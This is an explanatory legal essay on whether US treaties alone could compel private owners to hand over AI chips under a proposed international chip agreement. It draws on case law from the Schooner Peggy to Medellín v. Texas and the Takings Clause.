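# Whether the US treaty power alone can compel private parties to surrender AI hardware

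## What a chip treaty would demand and how a treaty becomes US law

A chip treaty is a hypothetical international agreement under which governments would move AI chips into monitored facilities, take them from their owners or destroy them. AI chips are the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Proponents want to halt or slow the development of advanced AI, and they start with the chips because, unlike software, chips are physical, expensive and countable. In the United States, private companies own most of these chips, so after the country joined a treaty, someone would still have to make the owners comply. US constitutional law determines who could do that and whether the owners would be paid.

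### The terms of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete draft of such an agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and bring the world's larger stocks of chips under inspection. Article V of its fifteen articles covers gathering the chips.

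The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations a second at sixteen-bit precision, the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor from 2022. Any set of chips with more than sixteen H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster if the chips sit in one place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same jobs. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so an owner with two servers would be covered after adding a third in the same building. The rule would therefore reach owners other than the giant AI companies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likens the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

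Scher and colleagues chose the number sixteen with training time in mind. They estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the scale at which monitoring of a training run begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the scale that the draft bans.

Once the agreement enters into force, each government has 120 days to find every covered chip cluster in its territory and bring it into a facility the government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the international inspectorate the draft would create. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Splitting a cluster to stay below the threshold counts as evasion. Before any chips are moved, even between two American cities, the government must give the inspectorate fourteen days'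 notice and the inspectorate must approve the transfer. A broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without supervision or sell its salvaged parts without permission.

The Director-General of the inspectorate may also change the threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold. An owner with two servers could then fall under the treaty without a new US Senate vote.

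What an owner would actually give up varies a good deal, and the word "surrender" hides the variation. The operator of a large data center might not lose possession at all. In their notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues explain that such a data center could stay where it is, under private ownership, as long as inspectors monitor it. The owner would keep the chips and lose much of the freedom to use them, since only permitted work, such as running older models, could continue. A smaller cluster might have to travel to a bigger facility, and its owner would then reach it over a network. The drafters do not think this "overly onerous", because cloud customers already work that way. (A cloud customer, though, chose to rent, and never bought the machine.)

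The draft also contains harsher forms of surrender. Under Article XI, as MIRI summarizes it, the Executive Council may respond to a confirmed violation by requiring "relinquishment of AI hardware", which means handing it over. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States would normally have to agree to such an order against itself. Article V provides for the supervised destruction of unwanted chips, and destruction also appears in the notes as something close to a last resort. Scher and colleagues write that centralized chips are easier to "disable" if a government persists in violating the agreement, while the matching note at If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, has "destroy" instead. Surrender can therefore mean monitoring, relocation, handover or destruction, and an owner's legal position differs among the four.

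All of these duties fall on governments. Article V begins "Each Party ensures", where a Party is a state that has joined, and none of its sentences has a chip owner as the subject. This matters more for privately owned chips than in most arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged its members to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads, all of which the governments already owned.

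For private industry, Scher and colleagues cite two other precedents, both acts of Congress: the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They add that the United States might centralize chips through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. Federal officials ordinarily need an act of Congress to use that power too. The drafters therefore do not seem to have counted on the treaty alone, though this does not settle whether a treaty alone could compel private parties to surrender chips.

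By early December 2026, no government had signed or formally proposed a treaty of this kind. The US–Chinese summit in September produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The nearest proposal came from Singapore, whose foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

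### Treaties, executive agreements and the Supremacy Clause

The United States makes international agreements in two ways. One is the treaty, which in US constitutional law means an agreement that the President makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 are present. The House of Representatives has no vote.

An executive agreement does not need the two-thirds vote. The President may conclude one alone if the subject falls within the President's own constitutional powers, or with the backing of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. International law binds the United States whichever route is used, so foreign governments have little reason to care about the difference, and diplomats tend to call agreements of either kind "treaties". The MIRI draft has "agreement" in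 its title, but that does not determine its legal form.

The form of an international agreement matters in US law because the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, covers treaties but does not mention executive agreements. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow them even when state law conflicts. Courts have nevertheless given some executive agreements domestic force.

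The Supremacy Clause covers treaties because of unpaid debts to British creditors. The 1783 peace treaty that ended the Revolutionary War promised these creditors that they would face no legal impediment to collecting what Americans had owed them since before the war, but several states had passed laws that obstructed collection. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, left it unclear whether a federal commitment bound state courts before the state's legislature had acted on it, according to the chapter *Article VI* in the Constitution Annotated, the Library of Congress's commentary. The framers of the new Constitution resolved this by making treaties binding on state courts without action by state legislatures.

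The Supreme Court applied the clause in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796). A 1777 Virginia law let people who owed money to British merchants clear the debt by paying the state treasury instead. When the creditors sued after the war, the debtors relied on that law, and the Court held that the treaty overrode it. According to *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, a historical essay from the Federal Judicial Center, this was the first decision to state that a treaty prevails over contrary state law.

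*Ware* gives chip owners a little reason to worry, because private Americans lost money under a treaty that the Court enforced without waiting for Congress to pass a law to implement it. But the judges only had to disregard one defense in a debt lawsuit. Enforcing the surrender of chips would involve taking inventory of a data center, deciding where its chips should go and arranging for inspectors to monitor their transport, which a court cannot do on the spot.

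A chip treaty would also reverse the usual roles in treaty litigation, because the government would rely on the text and a private party would resist it. In most treaty cases, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the main question is whether a private person can sue to enforce a right that a treaty supposedly gives. *Asakura v. City of Seattle* (1924) is typical. A city ordinance kept non-citizens out of pawnbroking, and the Supreme Court struck it down because a 1911 treaty promised Japanese subjects the right to trade on the same terms as Americans. Courts considering a chip treaty would therefore have fewer decisions to reason from than the long history of treaty cases might suggest.

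### Binding the nation and binding its people

A treaty can bind the United States under international law without binding people or companies inside the country. Once it enters into force, the other parties can hold the United States to it through protest, negotiation or retaliation. American law determines whether a US court will apply it to a person or a company. In the *Head-Money Cases* (1884), the Supreme Court said that treaties depend for their enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that made them. If those fail, the Court explained, the injured country may complain or even go to war, but the courts can offer no remedy.

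The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land that Spain had granted in 1804 in territory the United States also claimed. The 1819 treaty in which Spain ceded Florida provided that certain Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. Chief Justice John Marshall read these words as a promise to confirm the grants later. He reasoned that some treaty provisions are equivalent to an act of the legislature, so courts apply them directly, while others are more like a contract, which the legislature must carry out before courts can enforce it. Congress had not confirmed the grants, so the claimant lost on this ground too.

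Four years later, the Court considered the same clause again in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). By then the justices had a translation of the Spanish text, in which the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Marshall now concluded that the treaty itself confirmed the grants and that no statute was necessary. He also thought this reading was more sensible because, under international law, a change of sovereign does not normally disturb private property.

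A treaty provision is self-executing if courts apply it as law without an act of Congress. A non-self-executing provision needs such an act, called implementing legislation, and courts then enforce the act rather than the treaty. "Each Party ensures" looks, on a plain reading, closer to the promise Marshall saw in *Foster* than to the finished confirmation he found in *Percheman*, though the modern test comes from *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). *Percheman* is also a less helpful precedent for a chip treaty than it may look, because the self-executing reading in that case protected private owners. A provision that requires spending is non-self-executing, because only Congress can appropriate money. A clause promising payment for surrendered chips would therefore have to wait for Congress even if the rest of the treaty did not.

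Some commentators reject the doctrine of non-self-execution because the Supremacy Clause covers "all Treaties" and makes no exception for those that await legislation. Others reply that a non-self-executing treaty is still the law of the land, but imposes duties on the President and Congress and not on the courts. On this view, the President could have a legal duty to collect chips yet have no rule that a judge would enforce against an owner who refused.

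### When a treaty and a statute conflict

A self-executing chip treaty would have the same legal rank as an act of Congress. The standard authority is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), in which importers of Dominican sugar relied on an 1867 treaty with the Dominican Republic to challenge a duty imposed by an 1870 tariff statute. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution puts treaties and statutes on the same footing, and that where they cannot be reconciled "the last one in date will control the other", so the importers had to pay the duty. The Court added that the rule concerns only self-executing provisions, since a treaty that needs legislation contains no rule that a judge could apply against a statute.

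A later Congress could therefore release chip owners by passing an ordinary law. The United States would still be bound to China and the other parties, and would be in breach, but American courts leave such breaches to the President and Congress. An 1880 treaty left Chinese laborers already in the United States free to come and go, but in 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates that let them return. In the *Chinese Exclusion Case* (1889), the Supreme Court enforced the statute against a man who had left the country with a certificate.

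The later-in-time rule also lets a new treaty displace an old statute, but that hardly ever happens. The Federal Judicial Center counts a single Supreme Court decision, *Cook v. United States* (1933). The Coast Guard had seized a British ship carrying liquor, under powers Congress gave it in 1922, but farther from shore than a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed. The Court let the treaty prevail, but at the request of the government's own lawyer, because the Coast Guard had disobeyed instructions to respect the treaty. More often, judges read the two texts as compatible or, as in *United States v. Lee Yen Tai* (1902), require the wording to show clearly that the earlier law was meant to be displaced. Scholars suspect that this reflects respect for Congress, since a statute passes both houses and a treaty only the Senate.

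A chip treaty would probably not override an earlier statute that favors owners unless the treaty's wording were unmistakable. No treaty can override constitutional rights, whatever its date, as *Reid v. Covert* (1957) shows.

### Payment for taken property

The constitutional protection that matters most to a chip owner is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The government can still take property under this clause, but it must pay the owner.

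Just compensation is usually the fair market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The original purchase price and the profits the owner hoped to make don't count. Seventeen H100s, the smallest all-H100 cluster that the MIRI draft covers, would be worth roughly $530,000 at 2025 prices. The date matters because hardware loses value as newer chips arrive, and a ban on large training runs would presumably lower the price of the machines used for them.

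The Takings Clause applies most plainly where the government takes an owner's chips for itself. An order to destroy the chips leaves the owner just as badly off, though the government gains no chips. Monitoring is much harder to bring under the clause, because the owner still has the chips and governments routinely restrict the use of property without paying for it. Relocation falls between these cases, since the owner keeps title and remote access but loses physical control.

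### Three questions in one

Whether the treaty power alone can compel owners to surrender their chips is three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The treaty itself binds chip owners only if the relevant provisions are self-executing, in which case a court could in principle order an owner to comply based on the treaty alone. Otherwise, the owner has no enforceable duty until Congress creates one.

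The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, and the states keep the rest. Congress can already regulate interstate commerce, and that power probably covers a commercial data center with or without a treaty. Whether a treaty enlarges federal power matters more for a cluster that a university bought years ago and uses only for its own research. In that case, the government might want to argue that the treaty lets Congress pass a law it could not otherwise pass.

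A treaty might bind owners directly and still leave the government owing them full compensation. But the United States cannot be sued without its consent, and a right to compensation is of little use to an owner who has no court in which to claim it.

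## The schooner Peggy (1801): a treaty enforced against private claimants without a statute

The strongest precedent for compelling surrender by treaty alone is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. The Schooner Peggy* (1801). An American naval crew had captured a French ship and won it in a lower court. The United States then signed a treaty with France settling their quarrel. The Supreme Court applied the treaty without waiting for Congress to pass a law carrying it out, and took the ship from the crew and returned it to its French owners.

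### From the capture to the convention

Between 1798 and 1800, the United States and France fought an undeclared naval war, now known as the Quasi-War. American warships had orders to capture armed French vessels on the high seas. After each capture, a court decided whether it was lawful. If it was, the court condemned the ship as prize, so the owners lost it and the captors shared in its value. This gave American crews a financial reason to look for armed French ships.

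On April 23 or 24, 1800, the warship *Trumbull* ran the schooner *Peggy* aground a few miles west of Port-au-Prince, about a pistol shot from shore, and seized it. The *Peggy* was a trading vessel of about a hundred tons, with ten people aboard and a cargo of coffee and sugar. It also carried four small cannon, a few muskets and cutlasses, and dispatches for the French government from Toussaint Louverture, the general who controlled that part of the colony. The *Trumbull* took it to Connecticut.

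The district judge there ordered the ship's return. He presumed the guns were for self-defense, and he did not think a vessel stuck on the coast of Toussaint's territory was on the high seas. The government appealed for itself and for the crew. Justice William Cushing heard the appeal alone because the district judge's son was one of the *Trumbull*'s officers and stood to receive prize money. On September 23, 1800, Cushing reversed the decision. He had some sympathy for the French captain, but he found that the law made no exception for lightly armed traders. He condemned the ship and cargo, awarding half to the United States and half to the officers and men.

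A week later, on September 30, 1800, American and French negotiators in Paris signed a convention to end the conflict (Justia's condensed text of the case misdates the signing to 1801). Its fourth article required that captured property "not yet definitively condemned" be "mutually restored". The article applied from the day of signing, and if a court condemned a ship after that day without knowing of the convention, the ship had to be "restored or paid for". The French claimant's request for Supreme Court review is dated October 2, long before news from Paris could have reached Connecticut.

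Ratification took more than a year. According to the dates printed with the *Convention of 1800*, the Senate consented in February 1801, the two governments exchanged ratifications in July, and the Senate had to consider the text again in December because France had added a condition. President Jefferson proclaimed the convention on December 21, 1801, while the *Peggy*'s case was before the Supreme Court. By then, the crew had held a judgment in its favor for fifteen months.

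### Marshall's reasoning

Chief Justice Marshall first had to decide whether the convention covered the *Peggy*. The captors' lawyers argued that the ship had been definitively condemned a week before the signing, because Cushing's judgment was a "final sentence". Marshall replied that a judgment can be final for the court that gives it without settling who owns the property. Courts almost always condemned ships by a final sentence, so the word "definitively" would have added nothing on the captors' reading. He concluded that the article covered any ship still in dispute, which included the *Peggy* because an appeal could still have reversed Cushing's judgment.

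The captors also argued that an appeals court normally asks whether the lower court made a mistake, and that Cushing could not have made one about a treaty that did not yet exist. Marshall accepted the general rule but held that if a new law "positively changes the rule which governs" during the appeal, the appeals court must apply the new rule, even if that means setting aside a judgment that was right when the lower court gave it. He therefore did not need to decide whether a beach near Port-au-Prince was part of the high seas.

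This argument works only if a treaty counts as a law, and Marshall relied on the Supremacy Clause for that point. He conceded that nations generally look to each other's executives to carry out their agreements. But when a treaty affects the rights of people already in court, he wrote, it is "as much to be regarded by the court, as an act of congress". He also conceded that returning a ship, taken by itself, might be the executive's job. But the judges had been asked to uphold a condemnation, and condemning a ship that the law of the land required the government to return would itself break that law.

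Finally, Marshall wrote that in an ordinary private dispute, a court should "struggle hard" against reading a law so that it upsets existing rights. But when a treaty sacrificed rights acquired in war, like those of the captors, "for national purposes", he thought judges should give its words their plain meaning. If the nation had given up its citizens' vested rights, the government, not the court, should consider whether this was "a case proper for compensation".

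Marshall did not say that the captors deserved nothing, though that remark can easily sound that way, and he did not mention the Takings Clause. In 1801 the captors also had no court in which to claim payment from the United States. People with money claims against the government ordinarily petitioned Congress, which did not create the Court of Claims until 1855. The Tucker Act, which gives owners a general right to sue for compensation, followed in 1887. Marshall had separated enforcement from payment, and a modern chip owner would face both questions. A court could enforce the treaty at once, but someone else would decide on payment.

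### The merchants who lost their claims under the same convention

The convention also cost American merchants a great deal of money, and their attempts to recover it lasted more than a century. From 1793, French warships and privateers (private ships licensed to make captures) had seized many American merchant vessels. The merchants wanted compensation from France, and the US government had promised to press their claims, which became known as the French spoliation claims ("spoliation" is an old word for plunder).

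France also had grievances. In two treaties of 1778, made when it needed French help against Britain, the United States had guaranteed France's possessions in the Americas and given French warships and privateers special privileges in American ports. It did not defend the French West Indies, and in 1794 it promised Britain port privileges that conflicted with the French ones. In the negotiations of 1800, the French offered either to keep the old treaties and compensate the merchants or to sign a new treaty without compensation. The Americans at one point offered eight million francs to end the most burdensome obligations, but the French refused.

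The negotiators finally postponed both subjects in the convention's second article. The Senate struck out that article, and Napoleon accepted the deletion on condition that both countries gave up the claims it had covered. This freed the United States from the 1778 treaties, but the merchants could no longer expect compensation from France. Timothy Pickering, a former Secretary of State, later said that the government had "applied the merchants' property to buy off those old treaties".

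Congress twice passed bills to deal with the claims, but Presidents Polk and Pierce vetoed them. A third bill became law in 1885. It sent the claims to the Court of Claims, but the judges could only report their conclusions on each claim's validity, and Congress kept the final decision.

The leading case was the Court of Claims' *Gray v. United States* (1886). A French privateer had seized the schooner *Sally* in June 1797 on a voyage from Massachusetts to Spain, and a French court confiscated the ship and cargo because the crew list was not in the form that French regulations required. The administrator of the owner's estate later asked the United States to pay. The government argued, among other things, that the two countries had been at war, so France owed nothing for the seizure and the United States had given up no valid claim in the convention. The court rejected this argument.

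The Court of Claims then distinguished a nation's own claims from those of its individual citizens. If the United States had traded a national claim for a French one, no citizen could have complained. Instead, it had used its merchants' claims to pay off a national obligation. The court thought the government was plainly entitled to do this, but also that the bargain fell within the "intent and meaning" of the Takings Clause. The public had received peace with France and release from the old treaties, and the merchants had borne the cost.

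The judges also reported that Marshall, who had been an envoy to France in 1797, came to a similar view. According to a Senate speech they cited, he told an acquaintance that the government was under "the strongest obligation" to compensate the merchants. This account is secondhand and concerns the merchants rather than the *Peggy*'s captors, but it makes his 1801 remark harder to read as a denial that anyone should be paid.

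*Gray* is nevertheless weaker authority than its language about takings suggests. The judges declined to say that the claims were "property" for all purposes, because their value had depended on the government's willingness to press them. They said they were inquiring into a citizen's "ethical rights" against the government, which nobody could enforce without the government's consent. In *Cushing v. United States*, decided the same year, the court said that none of the spoliation claims it had seen so far had any chance of success under the standard it applied in other cases.

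Congress eventually paid some of them. Vandereedt (1991), in *Do We Have Any Records Relating to French Spoliation Claims?*, counts 5,520 petitioners under the 1885 act and at least four appropriations, in 1891, 1899, 1902 and 1905. An early twentieth-century newspaper report, *French Spoliation Cases Are Ended*, says that the court had decided 3,369 cases and Congress had appropriated almost $4 million, with about another $1 million still to be paid. Many claims were still unsettled in 1924. *The French Spoliation Claims*, a 1912 journal article, criticizes Congress for repeatedly reopening a liability that the judges had settled unanimously a quarter century earlier.

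Heirs and creditors were fighting over the money, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress was paying a debt or making a gift. The 1891 act directed that if the original merchant had gone bankrupt, the award should go to his next of kin instead of the people collecting for his creditors. In *Blagge v. Balch* (1896), the Court concluded that Congress had deliberately made these payments "by way of gratuity and grace, and not as of right". The money therefore went to blood relatives who were alive in 1891, and creditors and people named in wills got nothing. For this reason, a share of one Connecticut merchant's award went to his great-grandchildren, although their grandmother's will had left the remainder of her estate to a missionary society.

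*Blagge* interpreted an appropriation act, so it did not quite decide that the convention had created no debt. Still, both courts agreed that no merchant could have forced the government to pay. The convention ended the claims against France in 1801, and the first payments from the 1885 process came ninety years later.

A chip owner would be better placed than these merchants because chips are property in the ordinary sense, whereas the merchants had only a hope that their government would obtain money from a foreign one. The owner can also usually sue the United States for compensation, although claims that grow out of treaties face a special obstacle.

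### How far a ship resembles a data center

*Peggy* establishes that a treaty can defeat a private American claim to property without an act of Congress, even when the claimant has obeyed the law and already won a judgment. An owner who sued to keep a cluster of chips and won in a district court could therefore lose on appeal if a self-executing chip treaty took effect before the appeal was decided. But the treaty in *Peggy* was unusually easy for judges to enforce.

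The ship was already before a court because the *Trumbull*'s crew had brought it into port and needed a judgment to obtain their share. The Supreme Court could carry out the treaty by refusing them that judgment and ordering the ship's return. Most chip owners have already bought their hardware and are using it, so they have no reason to be in court. The government would have to find them and either bring a case or send officials to collect the chips.

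The captors' title was also incomplete. They would have owned their share only if Cushing's judgment survived the appeal, and the convention's fourth article let captors keep only prizes that had been definitively condemned before the signing. Marshall's sentence about giving up "vested rights" goes further than these facts required. A chip owner's lawyer would emphasize that, because a company that has paid for its processors, unlike the captors, has undisputed title.

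The captors' interest also differed from an ordinary purchase because it came from a naval commission and a war, and the United States was claiming the other half of the ship. Marshall mentioned the origin of these rights when he explained why he would not strain to protect them. He might have reasoned differently about a merchant who had bought the *Peggy* at auction after a definitive condemnation, although the convention did not require him to consider that case.

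Finally, enforcing the treaty in the *Peggy* case did not require the government to search or punish anyone. The ship was in an American port, and the court knew what it was ordering returned. Under the MIRI draft, the government would first have to find out who owned a covered chip cluster, which a court cannot do by reversing a judgment.

The wording of the two agreements also differs, though perhaps less than it first appears. "Shall be mutually restored" is in the future tense, much like the "shall be ratified and confirmed" that Marshall read as a mere promise in *Foster* 28 years later. That tense evidently did not stop him from enforcing the fourth article in *Peggy*. One explanation is that the article specified what had to happen to a particular class of property and judges could carry it out, whereas he read the *Foster* clause as requiring further legislation. "Each Party ensures"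 gives the task to governments and lets them decide how to do it. The modern test, which FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution* quotes from *Medellín*, requires that a treaty itself convey an intention to be self-executing.

The precedent would fit best if the government already held the chips. If officials had moved a cluster into a monitored facility under a self-executing treaty and the owner sued to get it back, the judge would be close to Marshall's position, because an order returning the chips would contradict a law that required their surrender. The owner could still argue that the officials had no authority to enter the building, an argument that hardly applied to the Peggy, which was captured at sea.

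### What a self-executing treaty cannot do

A treaty that courts apply directly still cannot do everything a statute can. The clearest discussion is in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. President Carter had negotiated a treaty that would give the Panama Canal to Panama, and planned to obtain the Senate's consent without asking the House. Sixty House members sued. Article IV of the Constitution says "The Congress shall have Power to dispose of" property belonging to the United States, and they argued that this ruled out disposing of it by treaty.

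The court ruled against them two to one. The majority noted that Article IV gives Congress this power but doesn't say that only Congress has it. The Constitution grants Congress power over foreign commerce in the same form, and everyone agreed that treaties could regulate foreign commerce too. The history also supported this reading. At the Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman proposed requiring the legislature's approval to cede territorial rights. The delegates instead chose to require a two-thirds Senate vote for all treaties, and later proposals from Virginia and North Carolina to restrict cessions also failed.

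The majority contrasted this with the rule on spending. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", which excludes any other method. The majority thought that a treaty probably could not impose taxes either, because bills for raising revenue must begin in the House. If so, a chip treaty could not fund its inspections through a self-executing levy on data centers.

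Judge George MacKinnon dissented. By his account, the canal property was worth about $8 billion, and he saw little difference between giving it away and appropriating the same sum, which would have needed the House's approval. He also had a good reply to the majority's argument from wording. The Constitution uses the same wording, that Congress "shall have Power," for declaring war, yet all sides accepted that a treaty could not declare war, so wording alone does not show which powers belong exclusively to Congress. The historical evidence still favored the majority, as did past treaties. For example, a 1955 treaty with Panama had transferred some land in the Canal Zone without legislation, while making other transfers wait for Congress to act. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

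Lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, but *Edwards* supports this less strongly than it supports the rule on money. The Constitution has no clause requiring that crimes be defined by statute, and Congress's power to punish piracy and offenses against international law is granted in the same "shall have Power" wording that the majority considered nonexclusive. MacKinnon quoted the constitutional scholar Louis Henkin, who wrote that the President cannot enact "criminal laws to enforce an arms embargo". The judges disagreed about whether Henkin's passage covered treaties or only a President acting alone. The better reason for the limit is probably that federal courts have long refused to punish conduct that no act of Congress has made a crime.

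For chips, this limit would matter as soon as an owner refused to cooperate. A company that hid its processors or split up a cluster would violate the treaty, but prosecutors could charge it only if an existing statute applied. If the treaty were self-executing, the government might ask a judge to order the company to comply, and courts can punish people who defy their orders. That could work against a known owner with a large, conspicuous data center, but it would do little to deter an owner the government had not yet found, because a court order has to name somebody.

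Under *Edwards*, a treaty could plausibly be used to surrender chips that the federal government already owns, such as those in its national laboratories' supercomputers. If the President and two-thirds of the senators present agreed to transfer these chips to an international facility, the House would have no constitutional right to vote on the transfer itself. It would still have some influence, because the government could pack, ship and guard the chips only with money that Congress had made available for such purposes.

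The decision does not extend to a private company's chips. Article IV concerns "Property belonging to the United States", and the power to give that property away does not include a power to acquire someone else's. The government could buy the chips, but it would need an appropriation. It could also try to take them under a self-executing treaty and leave payment for later, which is roughly what happened to the *Peggy*'s captors. The House would have no say in the taking, but the owner would have a claim for the chips' value, and no treaty could authorize the Treasury to pay it.

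## Medellín v. Texas (2008): when a treaty needs an act of Congress

The captors of the *Peggy* lost their ship because Marshall treated the convention with France as law that a court could apply directly. A chip treaty would work the same way only if it were self-executing, meaning that courts could enforce it without an act of Congress. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which concerned a murder conviction rather than property, is still the leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on when a treaty has that effect. The Court held that a treaty commitment could bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts, and that the President could not make such a commitment enforceable by his own order.

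### Fifty-one prisoners and a presidential memorandum

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, requires police to tell arrested foreigners of their right to have their consulate notified. *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal’s Judgment?* (Garcia, 2008) explains that a consulate may find the prisoner a lawyer or help collect evidence. American police do not always do so, and some foreigners have learned of the right only after being convicted. By then it is usually too late to raise the violation, because American courts generally refuse to reopen a case for a claim the defendant should have raised earlier.

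José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, confessed in 1993 to taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The police did not tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He later argued that the police had violated the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, but the state courts held that he had waited too long to raise the claim.

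Mexico meanwhile sued the United States before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction over consular disputes in a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. In March 2004, the ICJ ruled in *Avena* that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. It ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences "by means of its own choosing", even where state rules on late claims would have barred review.

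On February 28, 2005, President George W. Bush announced in a memorandum to the Attorney General that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the ICJ's decision. A week later, his administration withdrew the United States from the Optional Protocol. Medellín took the judgment and the memorandum back to the Texas courts, but the state's highest criminal court decided that neither was binding federal law. The Supreme Court agreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five justices, Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the outcome, and Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by two others. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

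### How the majority read the treaties

Nobody disputed that the United States had an international obligation to obey the *Avena* judgment. Medellín argued that the Supremacy Clause made this obligation binding on the Texas courts as law. Roberts replied that a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has implemented it by statute, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the Senate consents to it on those terms. Congress had passed no implementing statute, so the case depended on whether the treaties were self-executing.

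Roberts began with the wording of the Optional Protocol, which only gave the ICJ jurisdiction. A country can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it. The duty to obey came from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions in its own cases. Roberts accepted the executive branch's long-held view that this phrase was a promise that governments would act later. He pointed out that the article did not use "shall" or "must" and did not instruct domestic courts.

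Under the UN Charter, if a country ignores an ICJ judgment, the other side may go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought this diplomatic remedy was further evidence that the treaty makers did not expect judges to enforce ICJ decisions. The President and the Senate had joined the Charter knowing that the United States could refuse to comply and veto any response, and automatic enforcement in American courts would have removed that option.

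Chief Justice Roberts also noted that neither Medellín nor his supporters could name one country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding domestic law, although the Optional Protocol had 47 members and the consular convention 171. Finally, courts give great weight to how the executive branch interprets a treaty, and the executive branch had always maintained that these treaties created no law for American courts to enforce.

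Breyer accused the majority of demanding explicit language about self-execution that treaties almost never contain. Roberts called this a caricature. He accepted that many treaties of friendship and commerce are self-executing even though they do not mention self-execution. In *Kolovrat v. Oregon* (1961), for example, the Court had relied on an 1881 treaty with Serbia to let relatives in Yugoslavia inherit property in Oregon. He wrote that self-execution depends on whether a treaty's terms reflect a decision by the President and the Senate to give it domestic effect. Elsewhere in the opinion, though, he expected language "plainly providing for domestic enforceability", so lower courts can find support for either a stricter or a looser test.

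### One land treaty, two readings

Roberts and Breyer both claimed support from *Foster* and *Percheman*, in which Marshall read the same treaty clause about Spanish land grants in opposite ways. Roberts took the decisions as proof that a treaty's wording determines whether it needs an act of Congress, because Marshall changed his reading only after seeing the Spanish text.

Breyer thought the later history mattered more. He listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, and in 12 of them the treaty overrode state or territorial law or policy. He could find only two in which the Court had found a provision not self-executing: *Foster*, which the Court abandoned four years later, and a patent case from 1913. Roberts answered that the appeals courts had often found treaties non-self-executing, and that Congress had regularly passed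 implementing legislation, which left the Supreme Court few occasions to decide the question.

The two land cases also suggest a complication for any treaty between the United States and China, which would presumably have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts. If the Chinese version of a chip clause described an immediate legal change where the English contained only a promise, government lawyers could cite *Percheman*. A similar argument failed in *Medellín*, where Breyer found a present obligation to perform in the Spanish text of the Charter but did not persuade the majority.

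### Why the President could not act alone

The Bush administration agreed that the treaties were not self-executing but argued that they implicitly authorized the President to carry them out. Roberts analyzed this claim under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about private industrial property.

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons and ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' executives kept running the mills under federal direction. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no statute authorized the seizure and that the Constitution did not give the President the power to order it without one.

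Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

| Position of Congress | Strength of the President's authority |
|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum |
| Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority | Uncertain: the President depends on his own constitutional powers, though long acceptance by Congress can help |
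| The action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied | At its lowest |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with such emergencies and Truman had not used them.

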